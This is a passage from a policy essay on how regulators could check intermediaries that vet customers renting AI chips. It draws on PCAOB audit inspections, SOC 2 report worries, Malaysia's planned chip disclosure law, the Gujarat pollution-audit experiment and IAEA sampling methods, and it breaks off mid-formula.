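One warning sign is that the vetters had too little time. Suppose that tracing an owner through the registries and checking with a bank takes five hours on average. Then 4,000 applications need 20,000 hours, or about 13 people each working 1,500 hours a year. If the register lists only six vetters, they had at most 2 hours and 15 minutes per application. The time between application and decision is weaker evidence, because an intermediary can hold a finished file for a week to look thorough. A quick decision may also be innocent if the customer is a well-known listed company or is renewing. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has raised the same issue for SOC 2 reports. Its *Reviewer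 Alert* (2026) for May, written for accountants who check other firms' work, has an item on engagement hours as a risk factor.

A regulator could also look for customers whom one intermediary refused and another cleared. To let the regulator recognise a returning applicant without knowing its name, each intermediary could combine the applicant's company registration number with a secret key and enter a hash of the result in the register. The intermediaries would share the key but keep it from the regulator, which could otherwise hash every number in a company registry and look for matches.

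Tracking refused customers who apply to another intermediary might show more than the refusal totals. If 30 of the careful intermediary's 72 refused customers tried the lax one, it would clear about 13, while the careful one would clear none of 20 customers the lax one had refused. This example again assumes that anyone who fools the careful intermediary also fools the lax one. Someone who buys a clearance may also have tried elsewhere first, so a refusal followed by a clearance elsewhere is one of the few patterns that might expose the corrupt intermediary. Some cases would be innocent, such as a customer whose Chinese shareholder sold its stake between the two applications, so the second intermediary should have to record what changed. A customer that returns under a new company name would escape the check. Drawing lots would also make the pattern rarer, since repeat applicants would go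 back to the intermediary that refused them.

Even if few applicants try another vetter after being rejected, the vetters may not all apply the same standard. In Mexico City, only about 1% of vehicles switched test centres after failing, but drivers who stayed at the same centre got their second test free, which gave them a reason not to switch.

Regulators can also check whether order sizes cluster just below a threshold. If the fullest vetting starts at 1,000 chips, forty orders for 990 and two for 1,010 would suggest that someone is deliberately keeping the figures under 1,000. Pollution readings in Gujarat, India, clustered just under the legal limit in a similar way. To show this pattern, the register would need a narrow size band just below the threshold.

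Finally, the regulator can check whether the clearances are worded almost identically, a familiar worry with SOC 2 reports. The AICPA's peer review board is watching for accounting firms whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for every client, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. This year, anonymous former customers of Delve, a start-up selling AI-powered compliance certification, accused it of fabricating audit reports. They claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, Corporate Compliance Insights reports. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarity to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The accusers took their count from a leaked spreadsheet, and it does not prove wrongdoing by Delve.

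Delve's explanation would apply even more strongly to compute, because a regulator that prescribes the wording of a clearance must expect thousands of similar ones. The regulator should look at the parts that ought to vary. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that readers be curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. The careful intermediary might mention conflicting answers in 300 of its 3,928 clearances and the lax one in none of its 3,960, a difference that chance cannot explain. The lax intermediary could start inventing conflicts, but its files would not support them.

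### Counting chips and electricity

A regulator can also compare the intermediary's answers with figures that neither the intermediary nor the provider controls. Suppose a data centre reports 10,000 H100s while import records show it received 12,000. The missing 2,000 may be in a warehouse or at another site, or the operator may be renting them out to customers it never sent for vetting.

Malaysia plans to collect figures of this kind. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that a proposed law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the duty will cover only chips under US export controls. The government expects to put the bill to parliament next year. The minister has not said whether operators must declare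 models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the technology site Tom's Hardware. A regulator needs to know the model to calculate the chips' TPP, the measure used in the US threshold. Without serial numbers, an operator could show the same 1,000 chips to inspectors at two sites.

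Electricity is a cruder measure. According to Tom's Hardware, it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. If a busy H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, then 10,000 of them would need 14 megawatts, and 1,000 undeclared ones would add 1.4. A regulator could not tell that increase from customers running the declared chips a little harder. Power use is better at showing that chips are missing. If the site uses only 5 megawatts month after month, most of the 10,000 are idle or somewhere else. Johari has said that some firms rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

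National totals are even harder to interpret. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). That would power nearly 17 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. But many data centres do ordinary computing, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that only 55 of the 117 are operating.

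Even perfect figures would not reveal a false clearance, because a customer that deceived the intermediary appears on the register and rents the chips it asked for, so the totals match. Chip and power totals can reveal customers who avoided vetting, but the regulator needs to know about the customers to judge the vetting itself. Malaysia's ministry doesn't yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told reporters that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those who supply only the building and its services may not know who ultimately uses the chips. He recommended a secure, confidential way of reporting that would identify the affected data centres without exposing commercially sensitive information.

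### False alarms

The more patterns a regulator looks for, the more often chance will produce one. Suppose the careful intermediary has ten vetters, each of whom decides on 400 applications a year and refuses about 7. An honest vetter will refuse 3 or fewer by chance in about 7% of years, and in roughly half of all years at least one of the ten will. A vetter who sold all four of the corrupt intermediary's clearances would also refuse about 3.

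False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Oliva's test had a 5% chance of flagging an honest centre, which hardly affected her conclusion because she flagged 63 of the 80 centres. If only four had been cheating and she had caught them all, she would also have flagged about four of the 76 honest ones, so about half the flagged centres would have been innocent.

A pattern could also have an innocent cause other than luck, such as a batch of applications from one university. And it does not show which answers are false, so the regulator would have no specific clearance to question the intermediary about.

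Penalizing the pattern itself would also encourage intermediaries to manipulate it. Jacob and Levitt found that after Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, cheating rose in the weakest classes but not in the others. An intermediary fined for refusing fewer than 60 applicants would refuse 60, whether or not they were eligible.

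Governments sometimes act on suspicion. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related entities on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting chips. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Johari was more cautious about claims that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. He asked for the shipping manifests first, saying, "We cannot simply accuse" (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

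Chicago also checked before accusing anyone. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the school system let the two researchers choose classes to retest a few weeks after the spring 2002 exam. Specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets. The researchers suspected cheating in 76 of the classes. The rest were for comparison and included some with large gains but normal answers, which probably had good teachers.

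The most suspicious classes lost 16.2 points in reading, more than a typical year's progress. Classes with good teachers gained half a point, and classes chosen at random lost 2.3. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms only after these results, and it later began disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

A compute regulator that noticed the lax intermediary's 40 refusals could do the same. It could draw extra files from that intermediary and the same number from one with an ordinary record, then have inspectors read both sets without telling them which intermediary looked suspicious.

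## Inspecting a selection of the intermediary's files

Before anyone reads the lax intermediary's files, the regulator needs rules on which files to read, what counts as a failing and who is told about it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has worked under such rules for more than two decades. Congress set it up as a nonprofit corporation overseen by the SEC. A compute regulator could likewise appoint a separate body to read customer files and report its findings without naming the customers.

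### From selection to report

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 companies, and otherwise at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. Six firms are large enough for yearly inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

Three years would be too long for compute, because a clearance lets a customer start work, whereas an audit opinion covers a year that is already over. A customer with a few thousand chips could train a model and leave long before an inspector opened its file. If inspectors read a quarter of the year's sample every three months, they would do no more work in total but would find some bad clearances while the provider could still suspend the rental.

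The inspection team chooses which audits to read and which parts of each, and the firm has no say in either choice. The team picks some audits at random and others because they look risky. Within an audit, it concentrates on complex or significant areas, those with a higher risk of a serious misstatement, and those where inspectors keep finding faults.

A compute inspector with time for 60 of the 4,000 files could mix the two methods in the same way. Private companies with foreign parents are probably harder to vet than listed ones, so their files deserve extra attention. The inspector also needs random draws, since a corrupt intermediary would disguise the clearances it sold as ordinary entries. Some of the files drawn should be refusals. If the lax intermediary has padded its 40 refusals to 72 by adding blameless customers, an inspector who reads 10 of the 72 at random has less than a 1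 in 600 chance of missing all the padded ones.

For each chosen area, the PCAOB's inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit. Application 2,317, the clearance that Ruth Halloran signed on 30 July, shows how an inspection of a vetter might work. She stated that her staff had traced the owners through the company registry of each country involved. The inspector computes the file's hash, which matches the deposit, and finds an ownership chart with companies in the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The file has registry extracts for only the first two. When the inspector asks about the Cayman Islands, the vetter remembers looking at the extract on screen and not saving it.

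PCAOB inspectors would first discuss a gap like this with the firm and perhaps look at more papers. If they still thought there was a deficiency, they would send the firm a written comment form, and the firm could reply in writing. The intermediary might reply with a Cayman extract dated the day after the interview. This would help settle whether the customer is acceptable, but it would not show that anyone had looked in July. The inspector should record both facts.

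The firm also has 30 days to challenge a draft of the report before the PCAOB's board, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog article explains. Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC may decline, and if it accepts, it considers only whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious". Intermediaries deserve a similar right of reply, because inspectors sometimes misread files. But the intermediary should have to complete any missing check at once, since the customer is using the chips during the dispute.

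In the public part of the PCAOB's report, Part I.A lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers rules on the auditor's independence from its client. In Part I.A, the PCAOB identifies each client only by a label such as "Issuer A" and its industry, and omits the industry if it would reveal the company. A compute inspector would also have to omit the exact size of the order.

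Investor groups have complained about this anonymity. The company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, generally knows about an inspection, but its shareholders do not. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), in a letter that unions and other campaign groups also signed, asked the PCAOB to publish a list of the inspected companies. A public list of compute customers would defeat the purpose of the scheme, but the inspector could privately tell each customer that someone had read its file.

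### Criticisms that stay secret for a year

The inspectors also examine the firm's quality-control system, the arrangements meant to make every audit sound. They may interview the firm's leaders, read partners' personnel files to see whether pay rewards good auditing or winning business, and check how the firm decides which clients to accept. They look at how the firm supervises work that foreign affiliates do for it. They may also review audits that the firm's own reviewers have already read and compare conclusions.

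Nearly all of this also applies to an intermediary. An inspector would want to know whether vetters earn a bonus for each clearance, and whether the largest provider could get a vetter moved off its applications. If the intermediary hires a local agent to search registries in Singapore, someone should check the agent's work.

The PCAOB puts criticisms of the firm's quality-control system in Part II of its report, which it keeps secret. It publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to its satisfaction within 12 months. In March, the PCAOB (2026) released more of an earlier report because the firm had not dealt with certain quality-control problems in time.

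The deadline gives the firm a reason to fix the problems, but publication can come very late. PCAOB staff illustrate the timetable with a mid-2025 inspection of audits of companies' 2024 accounts. If the report is dated 31 March 2026, the firm has until 31 March 2027 to fix the problems. The board then decides whether it has, which in the past has taken between four months and three years. If that took three years, investors would learn of the problems in spring 2030.

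Providers and chip sellers, like those investors, would rely on clearances from an intermediary whose weaknesses they could not see. A secret period may still be worth having, because an intermediary that expects publicity will argue over every criticism instead of correcting it. But the period should be much shorter for compute, since three months is enough time for an intermediary to start ordering registry extracts.

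### What the inspectors cannot see

The PCAOB says its inspectors have "access only to the information that the auditor retained" and to what the client has published. They can't question the client's managers or open its books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. The same limit applies to every file inspection.

A compute inspector who reads only the intermediary's files has the same problem. Suppose the careful intermediary, by mistake, keeps too little evidence for something it signed in 5% of its files. The corrupt one has the same staff and does so equally often. The lax one, which rarely looks beyond the applicant's own chart, does so in 80%. If an inspector reads 60 files from each, drawn at random from all 4,000 decisions, the average results would be as follows.

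| | Careful | Lax | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with too little evidence, of 60 | 3 | 48 | 3 |
| False clearances, of 60 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The inspector does not need 60 files to expose the lax intermediary, because the chance that even five of its files would all be in order is about 1 in 3,000.

The corrupt intermediary will usually look the same as the careful one, because the 60 files have only a 6% chance of including any of the four sold clearances. An inspector would draw one about once in 17 years. Even then, the file might look normal if the vetter had left out the incriminating papers.

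Public records help inspectors a little. A PCAOB inspector can compare the file with what the client has published, and a compute inspector can look up a company in an open registry without telling the customer. If the extract in the file differs from the registry's record, the intermediary has to explain why. A corrupt vetter would therefore be safer omitting documents than forging them, and would have to choose buyers whose files look complete without the omitted documents.

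### What a deficiency rate means

Reporters and audit firms often sum up an inspection by the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. For example, in the latest reports, the PCAOB reviewed 64 of PwC's audits and found such deficiencies in six, or about 9% (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). This figure does not show that 9% of all PwC's audits are wrong.

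A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence when signing. The accounts may still be right, as the industry likes to emphasise. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents large accounting firms, reports that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies restate only after someone discovers an error, and inspectors who can't see the books are badly placed to discover one. The lax intermediary could make the same defence, since 99% of its clearances were right.

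The rate does not describe the firm's other audits either. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, which probably pushes the rate up. They also read only parts of each audit, so any faults in the other parts go uncounted. The PCAOB warns readers not to treat a report as a balanced report card.

The mix of risky and random files in the sample can change the deficiency rate even if the intermediary's work stays the same. Suppose 400 of the careful intermediary's 4,000 files are risky, and 20% of those have too little evidence, against 3.3% of the other 3,600. That makes 80 deficient files among the risky ones and 120 among the rest, or 5% overall. In the first year, the inspector reads 40 risky files and 20 others and finds about 9 deficient ones, a rate of 14%. In the second year, the intermediary's work is the same, but the inspector reads 10 risky files and 50 others and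 finds about 4 deficient ones, a rate of 6%.

To avoid this, the inspector should draw files at random within each group, publish a separate rate for each, and weight the two rates by group size to get the overall rate. Here, 20% of a tenth of the files plus 3.3% of the other nine tenths comes to 5%, however many files the inspector draws from each group. The estimate for the risky group will be imprecise in a year when the inspector reads only ten of its files, but it won't be biased.

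Chance also affects a firm's deficiency rate. If all 64 of PwC's inspected audits had been chosen at random, six deficient audits would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 19%. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, the lowest of the four largest firms, and 13% for KPMG, the highest. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, those rates mean three and eight deficient audits. Two equally good firms would differ by five or more deficient audits by chance in about one year in six.

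The rate also depends on which firms are counted. For 2024, it was 20% for the four largest firms, 26% for the six global networks and 39% for all the firms inspected, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors can also change how strict they are. The rate for the largest four rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. CAalley's *Audit firms anticipate lighter US inspection regime* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, reports that the firms complained privately that part of the increase came from inspectors picking up minor errors they would once have let pass.

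For the same reason, a falling rate cannot show that inspection improves auditing. The four firms' rate dropped again in 2025, to 8%, but either better audits or gentler inspectors could have caused the drop. To tell which, a regulator needs a measure that the inspectors don't control. A compute regulator with several intermediaries could assign applicants to them at random and begin inspecting them at different times, in random order. If the lax intermediary's refusals rose from about 40 to about 70 a year once inspections began, while those of an intermediary not yet inspected stayed at 40, inspection would be the most likely cause.

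Inspection can also make people cautious in unhelpful ways. Auditors' public reports must describe the hardest judgments in the audit, called critical audit matters. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund cites recent academic research suggesting that auditors follow "informal rules" about how many to disclose, partly so that the PCAOB will not single them out. Reports that disclosed any averaged 1.27 in 2024. Vetters who learned that inspectors always ask about conflicting answers might likewise settle on a safe number of conflicts to record.

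### Reading files or testing the system

The PCAOB is considering whether its inspections should give a firm's quality controls priority over its audit files. In June, Demetrios Logothetis said in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspectors now draw conclusions about a whole firm from a "non-statistical sample" of its audits, with little direct testing of its quality controls. He wants them to test the controls and use audit files to confirm what they find. In his view, bad audits nearly always result from a badly designed or badly run quality control system. One of his examples is the accounting firm Marcum, which, according to US authorities, grew faster than its capacity, leading to failures of supervision and documentation across its audits.

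In slides posted in August, PCAOB (2026) staff proposed that inspectors read 10 to 25 audits at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks. Inspectors would also read audits targeted for risk and others chosen to test particular controls. In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB examined 63 or 64 audits at each of the four largest firms. The staff suggest that at a lower-risk firm, inspectors could also rely on the firm's own testing of its controls if they repeated some of it. The signs of higher risk include staff turnover, private equity ownership, past inspection results, and the firm's pay and incentives.

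In the reports, a three-step scale from "audit failure" to little or no improvement needed would also replace Parts I.A to I.C. The public would no longer see findings that the inspectors considered less than significant, but would see some significant ones that the reports leave out today.

The large firms support the change in emphasis, as does the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026), which also asks for reports that concentrate on material matters. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that RSM, another accounting firm, wants inspectors to judge whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas" instead of looking for "documentation formalities". Auditors surely receive some petty findings, but in vetting the distinction is hard to draw. The missing Cayman extract in file 2,317 is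 a formality if the vetter saw the registry and forgot to save the page, and a serious failure if she never looked. Vetters are required to save the page because the inspector cannot otherwise tell from the file which of these happened.

Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund argues that emphasizing systems conflicts with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB. It quotes a Senate committee report saying that the board is to review particular audits as well as quality controls. It also argues that reading audits is the only way to judge a quality-control system, and notes that the largest firms check themselves by reading a random selection of their own audits. It fears that investors would learn less, because criticisms of a firm's system stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

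Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB set to consider draft strategic plan as stakeholders push competing priorities* that members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group take a more moderate position. They would let inspectors read fewer files only after the firms had shown, over a reasonable period, that their controls work. In response to such worries, Logothetis says that the PCAOB will keep reading files and does not want to bury findings. In April he told an advisory group that the new approach could mean reading more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

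Both sides have a point, as the three intermediaries help to show. An inspector might be quite impressed by the lax one's manual, training records and organisation chart, because its problems appear only in the files. So the critics are right that nobody can judge the system without the files.

But inspectors don't need to read many files to detect a system that has broken down. Suppose the lax intermediary's own reviewers read 400 files and report that 20 have too little evidence, when 320 actually do. An inspector who reads ten of the 380 files they passed will find, on average, about eight bad ones, and can stop relying on those reviewers. If the reviewers' verdicts hold up, as they should at the careful intermediary, the inspector can use the results from all 400 files after rereading only a few. This is a good reason to use a firm's own testing, as long as someone outside the firm repeats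 part of it every year.

A small sample is much weaker against gradual decline. Suppose new owners cut the careful intermediary's staff, and the share of files with too little evidence rises from 5% to 15%. An inspector who reads 60 random files will find about nine deficient ones instead of three. An inspector who reads only ten will find no deficient files in one year out of five after the cuts, and would have found at least one deficient file in four years out of ten before them. A regulator that rated the intermediary lower-risk on its past record, and so read only ten files, would be slow to learn that the record was out of date.

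Reading files is also easier to justify at an intermediary than at an audit firm. Auditors at a large firm may spend months on a single client, and reviewing their work is expensive. In the running example, vetting one compute customer takes about five hours, so an inspector could read the file in perhaps one hour. Sixty files would then take about 60 hours, which leaves little reason to trust the manual instead.

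The PCAOB's staff prepared the slides for discussion, and so far the board has not approved the proposals in them. Vien's headline, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, goes too far, because the SEC's approval on 2 November was for amendments to the standard on firms' quality-control systems. That standard, which takes effect on 15 December, requires firms to design such systems and report on them to the PCAOB every year. The board's agenda for 19 November included a vote on its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030.

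### Keeping the selection secret

An intermediary that knows which files the inspector will read can look as good as a careful one by properly vetting only those customers. If the inspector reads 60 of 4,000 files and vetting takes five hours per customer, the intermediary needs 300 hours, or 1.5% of the 20,000 it would need to vet everyone.

Choosing the files only after the intermediary has deposited its hashes, as described earlier, prevents this because there is no list to leak before then.

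The regulator can choose the random files by a method that the intermediary can check. It announces a formula in advance and names a future lottery draw. After the last deposit, it appends the winning numbers to each register entry's number, hashes each result, and selects the 30 entries with the lowest hashes. The intermediary can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody singled it out. The method also protects against corruption among the regulator's own staff, because an official bribed to keep a particular file out of the sample could not do so without someone noticing.

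Risk-based selections are harder to keep secret, because the criteria exist long before the files do. If the intermediary learns that inspectors always open the file of any private company that wants more than 1,000 chips, it will vet those customers carefully and neglect the others. Logothetis wants inspections to be unpredictable so that firms cannot anticipate where inspectors will focus. A compute regulator could change its criteria every quarter and tell only the two or three people who apply them.

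Those people may later take jobs in the industry, and intermediaries will want to hire them because former inspectors know best what inspectors look for. The regulator can require a waiting period before inspectors join a firm they have inspected, and it can change the criteria whenever someone who knew them leaves. Hiring inspectors from the industry also needs attention. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests that Congress ask whether PCAOB and SEC staff who came from the four largest audit firms stayed out of all decisions on their former employers' reports. An inspection body for compute vetting would have to recruit many of its first inspectors from the intermediaries, because few other people would know how to read the files.

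## Repeating a sample of the vetting

An inspector who reads a complete file learns that the vetter collected the right documents, but not whether they were true. Suppose that in application 1,108 a software company in Singapore asks for 900 chips. The file holds a registry extract, a letter from the bank and a signed statement by the only shareholder, a Mr Tan, that he holds the shares for himself. Documents in the file support every claim in the attestation, and the hash matches the deposit. But Mr Tan is a nominee, and the company belongs to a group in Shenzhen.

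To find that out, a different team has to vet the customer again, which is called re-performance or a back-check. They start from the customer's name and gather their own evidence. They order a new extract from the registry, ring the bank on a number they looked up themselves, and ask Mr Tan where he got the money for his shares. He may have no answer ready if the first vetters never asked him.

Starting afresh also works when the vetter left something out of the file. The corrupt intermediary's ordinary questions exposed its 4 buyers before it sold them clearances, so asking the same questions again should expose them.

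Re-performance takes longer than inspection, about five hours per customer instead of one, and the customer has to answer the same questions twice. If the re-checkers work exactly as the careful intermediary does, the 8 applicants who fooled it will probably fool them too. To catch those applicants, the re-checkers need extra time or sources, such as the provider's records of who logs in and from which country.

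The re-checkers should also work quickly, because they are judging whether the customer was acceptable on the day it was cleared, and its ownership may have changed since.

### Who repeats the work

A second intermediary already has trained staff, but it competes with the first. It might report disagreements to win its rival's business, or the two might agree to confirm each other's decisions. The regulator could instead set up a small team of officials or contractors who have security clearance and are legally barred from passing on names, even within the government. This team would have no commercial motive, but a foreign customer that did not want a government to have its file would object.

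Pollution regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat found qualified checkers who were not competitors. Engineering colleges there audited one class of factories and private firms audited another, so the colleges could check the firms' work but could not take their clients. A compute regulator could try a similar arrangement, perhaps with accountants who vet bank customers and agree not to bid for compute work.

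The regulator needs only one word back for each customer. A procedure might run as follows:

1. After the intermediary has deposited its hashes for the period, the regulator draws entries from the register, including some refusals.
2. It sends the entry numbers to the providers, who give the re-checkers the applicants' names. The intermediary does not learn which ones.
3. The re-checkers vet each applicant and record "accept" or "refuse" without knowing what the intermediary decided.
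4. Only then do they see the intermediary's decision, and they report "agrees" or "disagrees" to the regulator.

If the sample contained only cleared customers, a lazy team of re-checkers could write "accept" every time and be right about 99% of the time or better, depending on the intermediary. Including refused applicants exposes such a team and also shows whether the intermediary has been turning away blameless applicants to raise its total of refusals. Refused applicants have a good reason to cooperate, since they might get the chips if the re-checkers disagree with the intermediary.

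Providers want to keep their customers, so one might break the secrecy by warning a customer before the re-checkers call. Asking the intermediary for the names would be worse, because a corrupt vetter would know at once that one of the sold clearances had been picked for re-checking.

When the re-checkers disagree with the original vetters, the re-checkers may be wrong, so a third vetter should decide without knowing which side reached which conclusion. If the clearance turns out to be false, the regulator can tell the provider to suspend that clearance number without learning the customer's name.

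If the re-checkers report only that they disagree with an attestation, the regulator can't tell whether the customer is barred or is acceptable but the bank never confirmed what the attestation claims. The re-checkers could instead report separately on each of the attestation's claims about who owns the customer, on whose behalf it rents and who pays. The regulator could then see, for example, that one vetter's bank confirmations keep failing, while still receiving only a few words about each customer.

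### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that repeating an attester's work changes how the attester behaves comes from Gujarat. In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit and send it to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported the readings. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

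The rules required audit teams to have science degrees, limited them to 15 plants a year, and allowed them to lose their certification for a false report. But a plant could get an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking the samples. A compute regulator could likewise compare an intermediary's fee with the cost of five hours' work.

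Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the Board. Their sample was 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of them under the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

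- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Everyone knew the percentage, but the colleges arrived unannounced.
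- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old arrangement, without telling the plants' auditors, to see how honest the ordinary audits were. The auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit.

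Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. The difference, 29% of all readings, is the estimated share of false passes. In the running example's terms, the old system was nearly always lax or worse, but its certificates looked normal.

Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%, but the auditors still reported 39% of the particle readings as just within the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

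Nine firms worked under both arrangements at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found higher, more realistic readings under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining. In Gujarat, the same firm could be fairly honest at one factory and not at the next, depending on who paid it and whether anyone might repeat its work. This complicates the running example, which treats each firm as always careful, lax or corrupt.

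Plants also polluted less under the new arrangement. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The Board saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest auditor.

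In the experiment, about three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, so nobody could check their auditors. The share was similar in both groups, and the main result held when the researchers reweighted the data to account for the missing plants. They caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Compute vetting differs in at least one important way, because a second laboratory can repeat a chimney measurement, but two honest vetters may read the same ownership chart differently.

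### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new arrangement got the back-checks, the lottery, the central fund and the higher fee together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 80% came from the back-checks.

The parts probably need one another. An auditor who depends on the plant for next year's contract may risk being caught by a back-check rather than lose the client. A higher fee alone does little if the plant can pay more on the side, and random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence does not come from a randomized comparison.

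A second experiment, run at the same time, suggests that checking more often is not enough by itself. The researchers hired retired Board staff to roughly double ordinary government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, describes preliminary results in which the plants with extra inspections received more citations but did not significantly cut their pollution. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

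A compute regulator could isolate the effect of re-checks better by running a randomized trial for a year. As each application arrived, the regulator would randomly assign it a 20% or 2% chance of a re-check and tell the vetters which. The same vetters would handle both groups for the same pay, so if they saved more registry extracts and refused more applicants in the 20% group, the more frequent re-checks would be the likely cause. The drawback is that, during the trial, a corrupt vetter would sell clearances only in the 2% group.

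### What Gujarat did next

The Board's leadership approved random assignment, set fees and back-checks in 2012. Because the audit scheme came from a court order, the High Court had to approve the changes, and did so only in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported guidelines that required random assignment and double-checking of the auditors' work.

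The state carried out only part of this. It used new software to assign auditors at random, and it fixed their fees. But according to 3ie, which funded the study, the Board had still not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, and its officials read the audit reports themselves instead (*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). A former official said the Board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave a reason for putting off the back-checks, but 3ie suspects a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors. The state had abolished 223 of the Board's posts in 2018.

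India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later looked at 26 of the scheme's reports, covering 2017 to 2019. It found that chimney readings by the scheme's auditors did not match those from the Board's own inspections and from automatic monitors (*Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat). This does not prove that anyone lied, since a factory's emissions change from day to day. A college that repeated the measurement ten days later could have helped to settle whether the auditors' readings were accurate.

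India's national rules for environmental auditors (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment, leave fees to later guidelines, and make a government official's report final where it conflicts with an auditor's. But they let auditors take work directly from the companies they audit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) describes this as work for companies' own compliance, and quotes experts who say that the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. Nearly half of the posts on the state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, so officials will rarely have their own report to compare with the auditor's.

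Gujarat therefore kept the parts that a computer could run and postponed the back-checks, which required people to visit factories. The experiment tested only the full package, so it does not show how much of the improvement would remain without the back-checks.

### How many customers to re-check

Nuclear inspectors have a formula for choosing the size of a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and it cannot measure every container in a store. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the Agency instead aims for a set probability of finding at least one falsified item, if a country has falsified enough of them to matter. The formula is:

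n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

- n is the number of items to check.
- N is the total number of items.
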